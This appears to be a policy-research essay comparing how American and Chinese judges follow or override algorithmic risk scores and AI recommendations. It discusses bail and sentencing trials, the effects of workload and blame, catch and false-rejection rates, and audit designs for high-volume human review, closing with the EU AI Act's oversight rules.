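Researchers who compared risk scores' recommendations with American judges' decisions found that judges departed from the recommendations in 18% to more than half of cases, depending on the court. These rates vary too much between courts to show whether Chinese judges defer more. There is some evidence that pressure makes American judges agree with software, but it concerns pressure from elections and blame for mistakes, not caseload.

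### Two trials of one risk score

Most of the American research is about bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to go free until trial. Dozens of jurisdictions give the judge a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses the defendant's age and criminal record to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

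Researchers tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, in a randomised trial that assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout of the score and the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) says the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The researchers also had the recommendations for the other cases, so they could count how often judges' decisions matched recommendations the judges hadn't seen.

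*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the AI recommendation agreed with it in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) and overrode it in the other 24.5%. Judges who didn't see it still made the decision it recommended in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%). Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

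*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in this trial who received the score followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's own counts show that 70% is the agreement rate for judges who didn't receive it. Most of the decisions that appear to follow the software would have matched its score anyway.

The trial also allows a rough estimate of how often judges deferred to the recommendation when they would otherwise have disagreed with it. They disagreed in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. If seeing it never turned agreement into disagreement, it removed about 19% of the disagreements, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 32%.

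Deferring to the PSA didn't make the judges more accurate. Their error rate was about the same with and without the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone who then got into trouble. For missed court dates and violent offences, following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the judges made, largely because the PSA recommended cash bail too often.

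A larger trial in Utah covers 9,855 cases from four counties, where the judge makes the first bail decision online from a paper file, without a hearing or arguments from either side. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges were generally harsher than the PSA. Among all cases where judges did not see the score, 52.7% ended in cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. That share fell to 46.1% among cases where they saw it. Including departures in the other direction, about 5% of cases in each group, judges disagreed with the PSA in 57.7% of cases without the score and 51.7% with it.

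Judges in Utah overrode the PSA about twice as often as judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, yet seeing it changed agreement by about six points in both places. The Dane County judges' decisions were already much closer to the recommendations before they saw them, perhaps partly because each place has its own formula, so their lower override rate doesn't show that they were much more deferential.

Judges in Utah also work from files with little information and without oral argument, yet they reject the software's advice in half of their cases. Utah and China differ in too many other ways to isolate the procedure's effect on how often judges override.

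### Are the overrides any good?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

These judges worked quickly. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The recommendation still influenced them. The share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

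To judge the quality of overrides, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that release rate

Misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 18% of those released commit misconduct. If the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest scores and 16% of them committed misconduct, the judge's difference would be two percentage points. Using the same release rate for both keeps the method from treating a lenient judge as a bad predictor.

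Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers could estimate this from the cases of more lenient judges because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

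Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court couldn't have found the good ones by counting overrides. Pressure to agree would have suppressed the best judges' useful overrides along with the other judges' harmful ones. That might have reduced misconduct overall in this city, but in Dane County, where the recommendations did worse than the judges, full agreement would have increased errors.

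An important objection to this method is that a judge who cares more about violent crime than missed court dates could look unskilled while pursuing a different goal. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted each kind of misconduct separately, and the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The method would be much harder to use for Chinese prison sentences, because no single later event proves a sentence right or wrong.

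### Virginia judges who could ignore the score

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges kept the final say. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative sentence received one. The share was 42% in 2016, according to *Judging Risk*, which combines sentencing data with a survey of Virginia's judges.

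The score still affected sentencing near the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cutoff, who received the recommendation, with those just above it, who didn't. Those below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

Many of the overrides had little to do with predicting crime. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high risk scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants, but it rose by four. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe such deviations as a sign that judges had other objectives.

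Some judges may also have agreed with the advice but been unable to follow it. A strong majority in the survey said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and alternative sentences tended to be more common in places with more treatment services. Other judges disliked the tool, including one who wrote, "I also don't go to psychics."

Virginia's judges seemed to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac argue that such a tool is unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for deviating from it. Chinese courts with deviation alerts have created roughly that kind of penalty.

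Pennsylvania is a more extreme case. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a sentencing risk score that the state introduced in 2020 to help judges identify people for alternative sentences. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the research, judges routinely ignored the recommendations, and some interviewees didn't know their courts were supposed to use the tool. These findings come from interviews with 23 criminal judges and other legal officials, so they don't measure how often this happened.

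A larger Virginia study looks more favourable to the software. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes research on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Recommendations for alternative sentences increased low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed such a recommendation, compared with 25.71% when the judge incarcerated them instead. Yi-Jen Ho, the lead author, concludes that following the advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

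The second part of that conclusion doesn't follow from those two percentages. Judges may have incarcerated people who looked riskier for reasons the score missed. If so, the gap partly shows that judges overrode the software for the right people. The other explanation is that jail itself led to more crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years among offenders near the cutoff. They also found no robust evidence that adopting the score reduced reoffending.

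Ho's findings on race are a stronger argument for examining overrides. According to Tulane University, judges disproportionately denied Black offenders the recommended alternatives to jail, and Black offenders received jail terms averaging a month longer than those of similar white offenders. Ho suggests encouraging judges to pause and reconsider when they deviate from a recommendation, which is also one effect of a Chinese deviation alert.

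### Elections and the fear of blame

The best American evidence on pressure comes from bail judges who run for re-election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that these judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so following the advice more often doesn't seem to have made the public safer.

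This evidence is useful because the political stakes changed within a short time, but it doesn't fully separate deference to the algorithm from a general fear of releasing people. A judge worried about headlines might detain more high-risk defendants even if no software recommended it. If fear of release were the whole explanation, the same judges should also have rejected more recommendations to release low-risk defendants.

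A study of bail in Kentucky comes closer to isolating how protection from blame affects judges' decisions. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*, an account of the research for the Minneapolis Fed, that judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

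The predictions therefore can't explain the change. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has milder consequences for the judge when there is a recommendation, because the judge can point to the advice if a released defendant commits a crime. In the threshold model, that would reduce the expected penalty for adopting a wrong recommendation and make overriding less attractive. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also treat a recommendation as a default or as a sign of what policymakers want.

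Virginia's sex offender score may have had a similar effect. The state designed it to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders, but incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have.

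If these explanations are right, blame from voters or the press can be enough to make judges value agreement with the software as protection, even without a court president above them. The software's recommendation can then move them towards detention before an election, or towards leniency when the recommendation would help them defend it.

### What a test of workload would look like

The trials in Dane County and Utah randomised who saw the advice, but not how busy the judges were. Laboratory studies with ordinary people also provide little evidence about the effect of pressure. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases, but they had no caseload and no employer scoring their agreement.

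A proper test would compare busy and quiet periods and, within each, show the recommendation in only some cases. The effect of workload on reliance would be:

(agreement when busy and shown − agreement when busy and not shown) − (agreement when quiet and shown − agreement when quiet and not shown)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing judges the advice raises their agreement with it from 70% to 76% in quiet weeks and from 66% to 80% in busy ones. Busy judges may agree less with advice they haven't seen because they make more mistakes. The advice adds six points in quiet weeks and 14 in busy ones, so workload increases its influence by eight points. A study of only the judges who saw the advice would compare 76% with 80% and find a four-point difference, half the true effect.

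Such a study would need about 7,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that pressure had doubled the effect of the advice, from 5.6 points to 11.2. If researchers divided the 1,891 Dane County cases evenly into busy and quiet periods, the standard error of the comparison would be about four points, and they would probably miss even a doubling. The Utah trial is large enough, so its researchers could attempt this comparison if the court's online system recorded how many files each judge had waiting. But workload wouldn't be random, and busy periods might bring different kinds of defendants.

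Without such a test, the American evidence supports the idea that fear of blame makes overseers agree with software more often, but does not show whether lack of time does too.

### When an employer wants agreement

American judges have unusual freedom to ignore their employer's software. Staff at a private company may have much less. Staff at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth business that used the disputed algorithm nH Predict, were reportedly told to keep patients' care close to the length it predicted.

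In November 2023, patients' representatives sued UnitedHealthcare in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used a flawed AI program to deny care to older people on Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of public health insurance (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, 2023). The proposed class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

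The case was still going in late September 2026. It had survived a major challenge, and the company had to turn over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter writes as a critic of the insurance industry, and the allegations remain unproved.

A target like the one alleged in the UnitedHealth case would limit how far reviewers could depart from the predictions. For example, if a reviewer handled 20 patients a month and the employer allowed an average gap of half a day between actual and predicted stays, the gaps could add up to only ten days a month. One patient who needed to stay ten days longer than predicted would use up the whole allowance, and the reviewer would have to match the prediction exactly for the other 19.

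This would be more direct pressure than most Chinese judges are known to face, because the target would reward agreement itself, not just speed or a low appeal rate. The resemblance is strongest in courts with deviation alerts.

### Why Chinese and American rates don't compare

The American studies report four very different rates of departure. All four were measured, but the Virginia rate covers only low-risk offenders recommended for an alternative sentence.

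| Place and decision | Departures when judges had the advice | Departures when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| Utah, bail | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | 18% | No comparison group |
| Virginia, sentencing, 2016 | 58% | No comparison group |

In Shanghai, judges rejected 24.2% of the recommendations that prosecutors had made with AI support, almost exactly the same rate as in Dane County, Wisconsin. The similar rates are very little evidence that judges in the two places are equally independent.

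The Shanghai judges were responding to prosecutors' recommendations, which carry legal weight and may already have differed from the software's, whereas the Wisconsin judges had a printout they could discard.

A choice between two options also produces a lot of agreement by chance. In Dane County, judges who hadn't seen the score released 75% of defendants without cash bail, and the PSA would have recommended this for 64%. If the two decisions were unrelated, they would still have agreed in about 57% of cases. A judge and a program that each choose a prison term in months would match by chance much less often.

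The American tools are also much simpler than some Chinese ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk scores rely on older statistical methods, and the PSA has only nine inputs. The finding that judges don't rely too heavily on such scores may not hold for a language model that reads the whole file and writes a persuasive argument. The bail studies also don't cover drafting or similar-case searches.

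Judges also differ within a country. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more or less strongly to the tool, and the estimated effects vary with the judge. An average from a few American courts therefore can't serve as the normal rate for judges outside China.

The purpose of overriding also differs between court systems. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They argue that common law courts understand reliability as accuracy in the individual case, which the parties can test through opposing arguments, while Chinese courts give more weight to reliability across the system, which central oversight is supposed to secure. An unusual judgment may therefore look like proper attention to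 the facts in a common law court and like a consistency problem in a Chinese one.

### How much depends on China's political system?

As in China, recommendations influence judges' decisions in the United States, and judges there seem to value them as protection from blame. Heavy reliance on prosecutors also predates modern software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. The high rates at which Chinese judges accept the sentences prosecutors propose therefore don't alone require an explanation specific to China's politics.

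The more distinctive feature of Chinese courts is that one hierarchy supplies the software, scores the judges and can hold back a judgment. The American judges in these studies faced pressure from elections or possible criticism, but they could ignore a recommendation without first persuading a court president. That probably partly explains why judges in Virginia could gradually stop using a tool, while a Chinese judge can't clear a deviation alert by ignoring it. This is an inference from how the institutions work, since no study has tested the same tool on the same kind of case in both systems.

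This kind of hierarchy can exist without one-party rule, since a company can also choose the software, set the targets and discipline the staff who review the software's output. A reviewer's relationship with their employer may predict whether they will disagree with the software better than their country's form of government does. If so, an insurance reviewer with a target for agreeing with the software may have more in common with a Chinese judge than an American judge does.

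China's political system matters more for what the hierarchy asks of judges and for who can challenge it. Party bodies help assess courts, and leaders who review draft judgments consider political and social effects as well as the law. Lim and Akdemir write that transparency in common law systems lets the parties contest a decision, while in China it mainly lets supervisors see the process. In the UnitedHealth case, outsiders used a lawsuit to obtain internal information about the software. A Chinese defendant usually has no comparable way to find out whether an alert changed the sentence.

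A comparison with the United States can't fully separate the effects of politics from those of the legal system. Lim and Akdemir consider the objection that China differs from common law countries in both court procedure and form of government, so a comparison with European civil law courts would better isolate the effect of procedure. They reject it for their purpose, which is to show that shared terms hide different meanings. But the objection is a good one when the question is how pressure affects overrides. A better comparison would be a democracy with career judges, regular appraisals and promotion by senior judges, especially if its courts adopted similar software. If judges there also gave up justified objections to avoid trouble with their superiors, the career hierarchy would be a more likely cause than one-party rule.

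## How should human review be designed when volume is high?

High-volume review is useful when reviewers reject wrong recommendations and leave right ones alone. A court or company can make this more likely by changing what reviewers see first, how much work an override takes, how much time they have and who reads the records. Experiments support some of these changes, though none of the experiments took place in a working court. The rest are supported only by reasoning. Most of the changes take up reviewers' time, so a court needs to know whether they improve reviewers' decisions, which it can't tell from an override rate.

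### Good and bad overrides

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and judges override 60. The override rate is 6%, but the judges could have caught anywhere from none to all 50 of the errors, depending on which recommendations they overrode.

| | Careful judges | Careless judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 15 | 55 |
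| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 100 |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 90% | 10% |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 1.6% | 5.8% |

With no review, 50 decisions would be wrong. The careful judges reduce that to 20, and the careless ones double it to 100.

A court should therefore report two rates:

catch rate = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

false rejection rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

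It needs both. A judge who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, and a judge who accepts everything never rejects a right recommendation.

Whether review helps also depends on how often the software is wrong. If e is the share of wrong recommendations, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when:

e × catch rate > (1 − e) × false rejection rate

When 5% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one for most of their rejections to be correct. The careful judges are 57 times as likely, and the careless ones are less than twice as likely. If the software improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the threshold rises to 99 times, which even the careful judges would fall short of.

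A judge may also correct only part of an error. If the software suggests 36 months, the right sentence is 24 and the judge imposes 32, the judge has caught the error but removed only a third of it. In sentencing cases, a court should also record how many months of error remain.

To measure deference, a court also needs a comparison group of cases in which judges don't see the recommendation, as in Dane County. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-assisted predictions, used such a group to calculate how often people would have made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its recommendations.

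### When experts disagree about the right answer

To calculate either rate, someone must decide which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that legal proceedings have no right answer independent of procedure, since only another legal procedure can assess the result of the first.

A court can still produce a usable estimate by having three experienced judges from elsewhere each decide the same random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the recommendation or the original judgment. If all three reach a result well away from the recommendation, the court counts the recommendation as clearly wrong. If they split, the court counts it as disputed. The court then calculates both rates twice, first treating disputed recommendations as right and then as wrong.

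Suppose the panel's results imply that 30 of the 1,000 recommendations were clearly wrong, 40 were disputed and 930 were right. The judges overrode 27 of the wrong ones, 18 of the disputed ones and 15 of the right ones. If disputed recommendations count as right, the catch rate is 27 ÷ 30, or 90%, and the false rejection rate is 33 ÷ 970, or 3.4%. If they count as wrong, the catch rate is 45 ÷ 70, or 64%, and the false rejection rate is 15 ÷ 930, or 1.6%. The court should publish both pairs of rates. A wide gap between the pairs means the law or sentencing practice is unsettled, and the court shouldn't blame individual judges for it.

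This method measures agreement with experienced judges, who may all make the same mistake. They also work from the case file and can't question a witness again.

### Auditing the recommendations that judges accept

Deviation alerts miss wrong sentences that look normal, such as the 25 months in the invented theft case. To find them, a court has to audit accepted recommendations as well as overrides. It also needs both to calculate what share of wrong recommendations judges catch.

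A small audit can expose careless review, but finding no mistakes doesn't prove that the review was careful. The careless judges in the example accepted 940 recommendations, 45 of them wrong, so an audit of 100 acceptances would find about five mistakes. The careful judges left five mistakes among their 940, and an audit of 100 would often find none. A clean sample of 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 28 of the 940 cases, so the court could conclude only that the judges caught at least 62% of the wrong recommendations. A clean sample of 300 would raise that minimum to 83%.

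If three judges each review 100 cases at Shenzhen's average of 2 hours 41 minutes per case, the audit takes about 800 hours. That is 30% of the time a court with 1,000 cases spends on its whole caseload, but only 0.3% for a city with 100,000 cases. Because the sample needed hardly grows with the number of cases, a city or province should run the audit. It can also more easily find judges who don't know the colleague they are checking.

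The statistics are standard, but the idea that audits would make judges more careful rests only on reasoning. An audit could also backfire if court leaders turned its findings into another performance target for individual judges.

### Planting known errors

Test cases avoid much of the dispute over right answers. Staff take a closed case, alter it so that the recommendation is plainly wrong, and put it in a reviewer's queue. They might delete a previous conviction from the extracted facts or attach a provision that doesn't apply. The system removes the case before anyone issues a judgment.

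In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Some of the figures contained planted errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counted, they caught only 31%.

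If a court tested its reviewers by planting only typing errors, the results would overstate how well they catch errors in general. The tests should match the mistakes the software makes in real cases, including legal and factual ones that take effort to find.

Testing would take a moderate amount of judges' time. If 2% of a Shenzhen judge's 744 cases were tests, the judge would spend about 40 hours a year on 15 test cases. Fifteen cases are too few to grade one judge. A judge who caught 12 of 15 errors would have a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. Pooling the results of 100 judges would narrow the margin of error for the group's catch rate to about two percentage points either way.

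Planted cases suit paper review, since a court can't stage a hearing with invented parties. Judges may learn to recognise the planted cases and relax on the others. They may also resent the deception, so the court should announce the programme even if it doesn't identify the cases. Beck and colleagues' experiment supports planting errors to measure review, but it didn't test whether doing so makes people more alert.

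### Recording a first view

Wu and Lin suggest that judges form an initial opinion before they consult AI. A system could enforce this by hiding its recommendation until the judge enters a provisional result and the main reason for it. It could then lock the entry so that the court could see any later change, such as the shift from 24 months to 32 in the earlier anchoring example. Judges in Shenzhen also decide first, but the process there doesn't appear to include a locked record.

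Some experimental evidence supports making people wait for AI suggestions or ask for them. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which either step led people to adopt the suggestions more critically.

But people who record their own view first can still move towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate on their own, then a final one after seeing the AI's figure. Statistically, the final estimate gave a weight of 0.55 to their own figure and 0.44 to the AI's. If those weights held for sentencing, which nobody has tested, a judge who recorded 24 months and then saw 36 would settle on about 29. The pathologists moved towards the AI's figure whether it would have made their estimate better or worse, and they moved further under time stress.

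If recording a first view takes three minutes per case, a judge with 744 cases would spend about 37 hours a year on it. A hurried judge may type a placeholder, and some judges may already have seen the prosecutor's number. Judges could also become too attached to a hasty first view, particularly if a division head can read it and ask why they changed their mind. First views are still worth recording for the data alone, provided that only the auditors can see them.

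### Giving reasons for acceptance as well as override

Deviation alerts make judges explain themselves when they depart from the expected result. A court could instead require judges to write a sentence or two whether they accept or override that result, naming the fact or rule that decided the matter. It would not automatically send either kind of decision to a superior.

Tao and colleagues tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a theory with fictitious references. The 129 students in the comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and about half also had to write a reason for every decision.

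When students had to give reasons, acceptance of flawed suggestions fell from 65% to 41%, so the catch rate rose from 35% to 59%. Acceptance of sound suggestions went from 81% to 86%, which could be due to chance, but the false rejection rate didn't get worse.

This is probably the best experimental support for any of the measures here, but the reasons students gave were often poor. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed one. The requirement seems to have helped partly by slowing students down. Among those who didn't accept all eight suggestions, the median time to complete the task rose from two minutes to five. Judges would soon develop stock phrases, or have a language model write the reasons, and the effect might fade.

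Beck and colleagues' experiment complicates the argument that overrides should be easy. Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They caught fewer errors than the others, but they also made fewer false rejections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who could simply click "incorrect", and even that small difference disappeared in the full statistical model. A burden on overrides therefore seems to discourage good and bad ones alike. Whether that is acceptable depends on which mistake does more harm. (It also suggests that a court could raise its override rate by removing the burden without getting any more accurate.)

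Even if accepting and rejecting a draft require the same paperwork, rejecting it takes more work if the judge then has to rewrite three pages. A drafting tool that can write reasons for any result could reduce this gap by writing a new draft for the result the judge prefers, though the judge would still have to check it.

### Who sees the deviation data

A court could weaken judges' incentive to stay close to the average by keeping deviations out of personal appraisals and giving leaders only totals by type of case. Individual records would go to an audit office with no say over promotion, bonuses or quota posts.

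The drawback is that a division head would lose an early sign that a judge was careless, and a corrupt judge would be harder to spot. The audit office could still pass a case to investigators if there was other evidence, such as a judge's undisclosed link to a litigant. A court could also count confirmed mistakes in judges' appraisals, as long as it didn't treat distance from the average as a mistake.

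In a small division, the leaders may already know whose drafts are unusual, and they still read many drafts in leadership review. In that case, the rule would change little besides the paperwork.

The case for this measure rests only on reasoning. The nearest evidence is the study of American bail judges before elections, but it did not test the effect of removing the personal stakes. The SPC could test this by removing deviation data from appraisals in randomly chosen courts for a year and comparing both rates with those in other courts, since a rise in overrides alone would prove little.

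### Reserving some of the saved time

A court could reserve a fixed share of the time AI saves for checking, rather than using all of it to handle more cases. If Shenzhen's court set aside a quarter of the 55 minutes its system reportedly saves per document, about 14 minutes per case, a judge who now handles 744 cases in 2,000 hours would handle about 686. A city with Shenzhen's 1,173 judges would need roughly 100 more to keep up with the same caseload. Without them, cases would wait, and delays can also harm people. A worker may need unpaid wages to cover the rent, and a defendant may be detained awaiting trial for longer than the offence deserves.

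Courts could reserve less review time for routine cases. A judge might spend two minutes on an uncontested loan claim and an hour on a disputed signature, with an average of 14 minutes across the docket.

A court would have to lower the number of closed cases it expects by the same proportion. If it kept ranking judges or divisions on closing time, judges would use the reserve to close cases. A timer that stopped judges from approving a draft too soon would be easy to get around, because a judge could open the draft and work on another file while the timer ran.

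There is little direct evidence that extra time improves review. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time taken and accuracy, although people who took longer were more accurate once the model controlled for other factors. Nobody assigned them more or less time, so the link may reflect differences between the people rather than an effect of time. The case for a reserve therefore rests mostly on reasoning. A judge probably can't check a case file without time to open it, but nobody knows how many errors judges would catch in the 14 minutes.

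### Letting the people affected see the recommendation

A defendant may spot in seconds a mistake that a judge would need an hour to find. The defendant in the invented theft case knows about the repayment, and the borrower in the invented loan dispute would notice that the system's list of issues left out the forged signature.

Wu and Lin propose giving the defence access to the tools. A court could send both sides the extracted facts, the similar cases and the recommendation some days before the hearing, and let them object. This would take the judge little time when nobody objects. When someone does, the parties might spend longer arguing about the software than about the case. Technology companies may also resist, citing trade secrecy.

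Access would help people with good lawyers most, and most defendants in plea-leniency cases have only a duty lawyer. A predicted sentence could also frighten a defendant into pleading guilty, and it would give both sides the same number to anchor on. Showing the extracted facts first and the number later would reduce these problems somewhat, since factual mistakes are the ones the parties are best able to correct.

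No experiment has tested this in court. Lin and Ma found that prosecutors' recommendations may have less influence when the defendant has a lawyer. This observational finding is consistent with the idea, but lawyers do much more than read a recommendation, and their other work could also explain the finding.

### When fewer overrides are better

All these measures could make review worse if the software is good and the reviewers aren't. If reviewers performed like the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment, and 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, then without written reasons they would leave about 33 errors uncorrected and reject about 180 correct recommendations, for a total of about 213 wrong decisions. Written reasons would reduce the total to about 154, but accepting every recommendation would result in only 50.

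The calculation is unfair to the students in some respects. Half of the suggestions they saw were flawed, and people probably reject less when nearly everything they see is right. Rejecting a sound writing suggestion can also be a matter of taste. But a court still has to know how accurate its software is before it encourages overrides, because at the students' rates, review without reasons reduces errors only if more than 35% of recommendations are wrong, and review with reasons only if more than 19% are.

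Research on bail gives another reason for caution. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The model presumably followed the judges' usual practice and dropped some of their inconsistency. An average of past decisions can therefore be better than a new decision by any one of the judges who made them, at least where the past decisions aren't all wrong in the same way.

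Easier overrides may also widen the gaps that Wu Yuhao found between judges' sentences, and a defendant who serves extra months because their judge was stricter has a legitimate complaint. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from researchers in several disciplines, defines oversight to include reducing the risks that human intervention adds as well as those from the AI.

Courts can best answer the complaint about unequal treatment by making good overrides benefit everyone. If several judges record that the software misses repayments, the court should correct the software so that every defendant who has repaid a victim gets credit, including those whose judges didn't notice. If a judge keeps lowering sentences for a reason no colleague would accept, the audit should find that too. Each override then serves as a report of a possible fault, and fewer overrides will be needed later.

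None of this justifies accepting every recommendation. The 50 wrong decisions in the example also harm people, and several may come from the same fault. Unlike one judge's bad habits, which affect only that judge's cases, a software fault can affect every similar defendant in a city.

### When review exists only on paper

When there are too many cases to check each one properly, reviewing some thoroughly can catch more errors than reviewing all of them briefly. Suppose a reviewer has 100 hours for 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each and catches 10% of the errors finds five. A reviewer who instead spends half an hour on each of 200 randomly chosen cases and catches 80% of the ten errors there finds eight. If staff can pick out 200 riskier cases that contain half of the errors, the same thorough review finds 20. These catch rates are invented,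 and a quick look may catch far more than 10% of obvious errors such as swapped digits.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report support for this kind of selection from a reanalysis of bail data. Using a model only where judges made systematic mistakes did better than leaving every decision to judges. Using it for every decision gave ambiguous results that depended on which policy one preferred.

Selective review leaves 800 people without a human check, and they should know this. Promising human review to everyone may not serve them much better, because six minutes of attention may be worth very little. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), people who oversee AI under poor conditions may end up approving its decisions automatically and bearing responsibility for results they could not influence. A nominal reviewer mostly protects the institution, because the decision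 then has a person's name on it.

Full automation with a right of appeal may also correct more mistakes than a rushed check. If 30 of the 50 wrong decisions harm the person concerned and 40% of those people appeal, a careful appeal body could correct up to 12. The other 18 decisions would stand, probably including many against people too poor, ill or badly informed to appeal. Most of the 20 mistakes that favoured the person would also stand because nobody would appeal them, even if someone else lost out.

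Automated decisions with a right of appeal are easiest to defend when the answer is simple to check, the harm is small and reversible, the institution discloses that no human decided, and the appeal is free and goes to someone with time to hear it. Calculating a court fee could qualify, but setting a prison sentence doesn't, because the defendant may serve months of it before winning an appeal. The SPC's 2022 opinions rule out AI judgments anyway. If a Chinese court can't check its AI's recommendations, it may be more honest to stop showing them in cases where a wrong one would do the most harm.

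*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the legal argument that a human who supervises a running system well and can step in may protect people better than one who must take part in every decision. That depends on whether the supervisor can find the bad cases, so audits and planted errors are still needed.

### The EU's oversight duty

The current text of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The Act treats many uses of AI in legal proceedings as high-risk.

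The duty doesn't apply yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amending law, in effect since 27 July, postponed the rules for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European court could therefore use an unchanged tool for more than three more years before article 14 applies to it.

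The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

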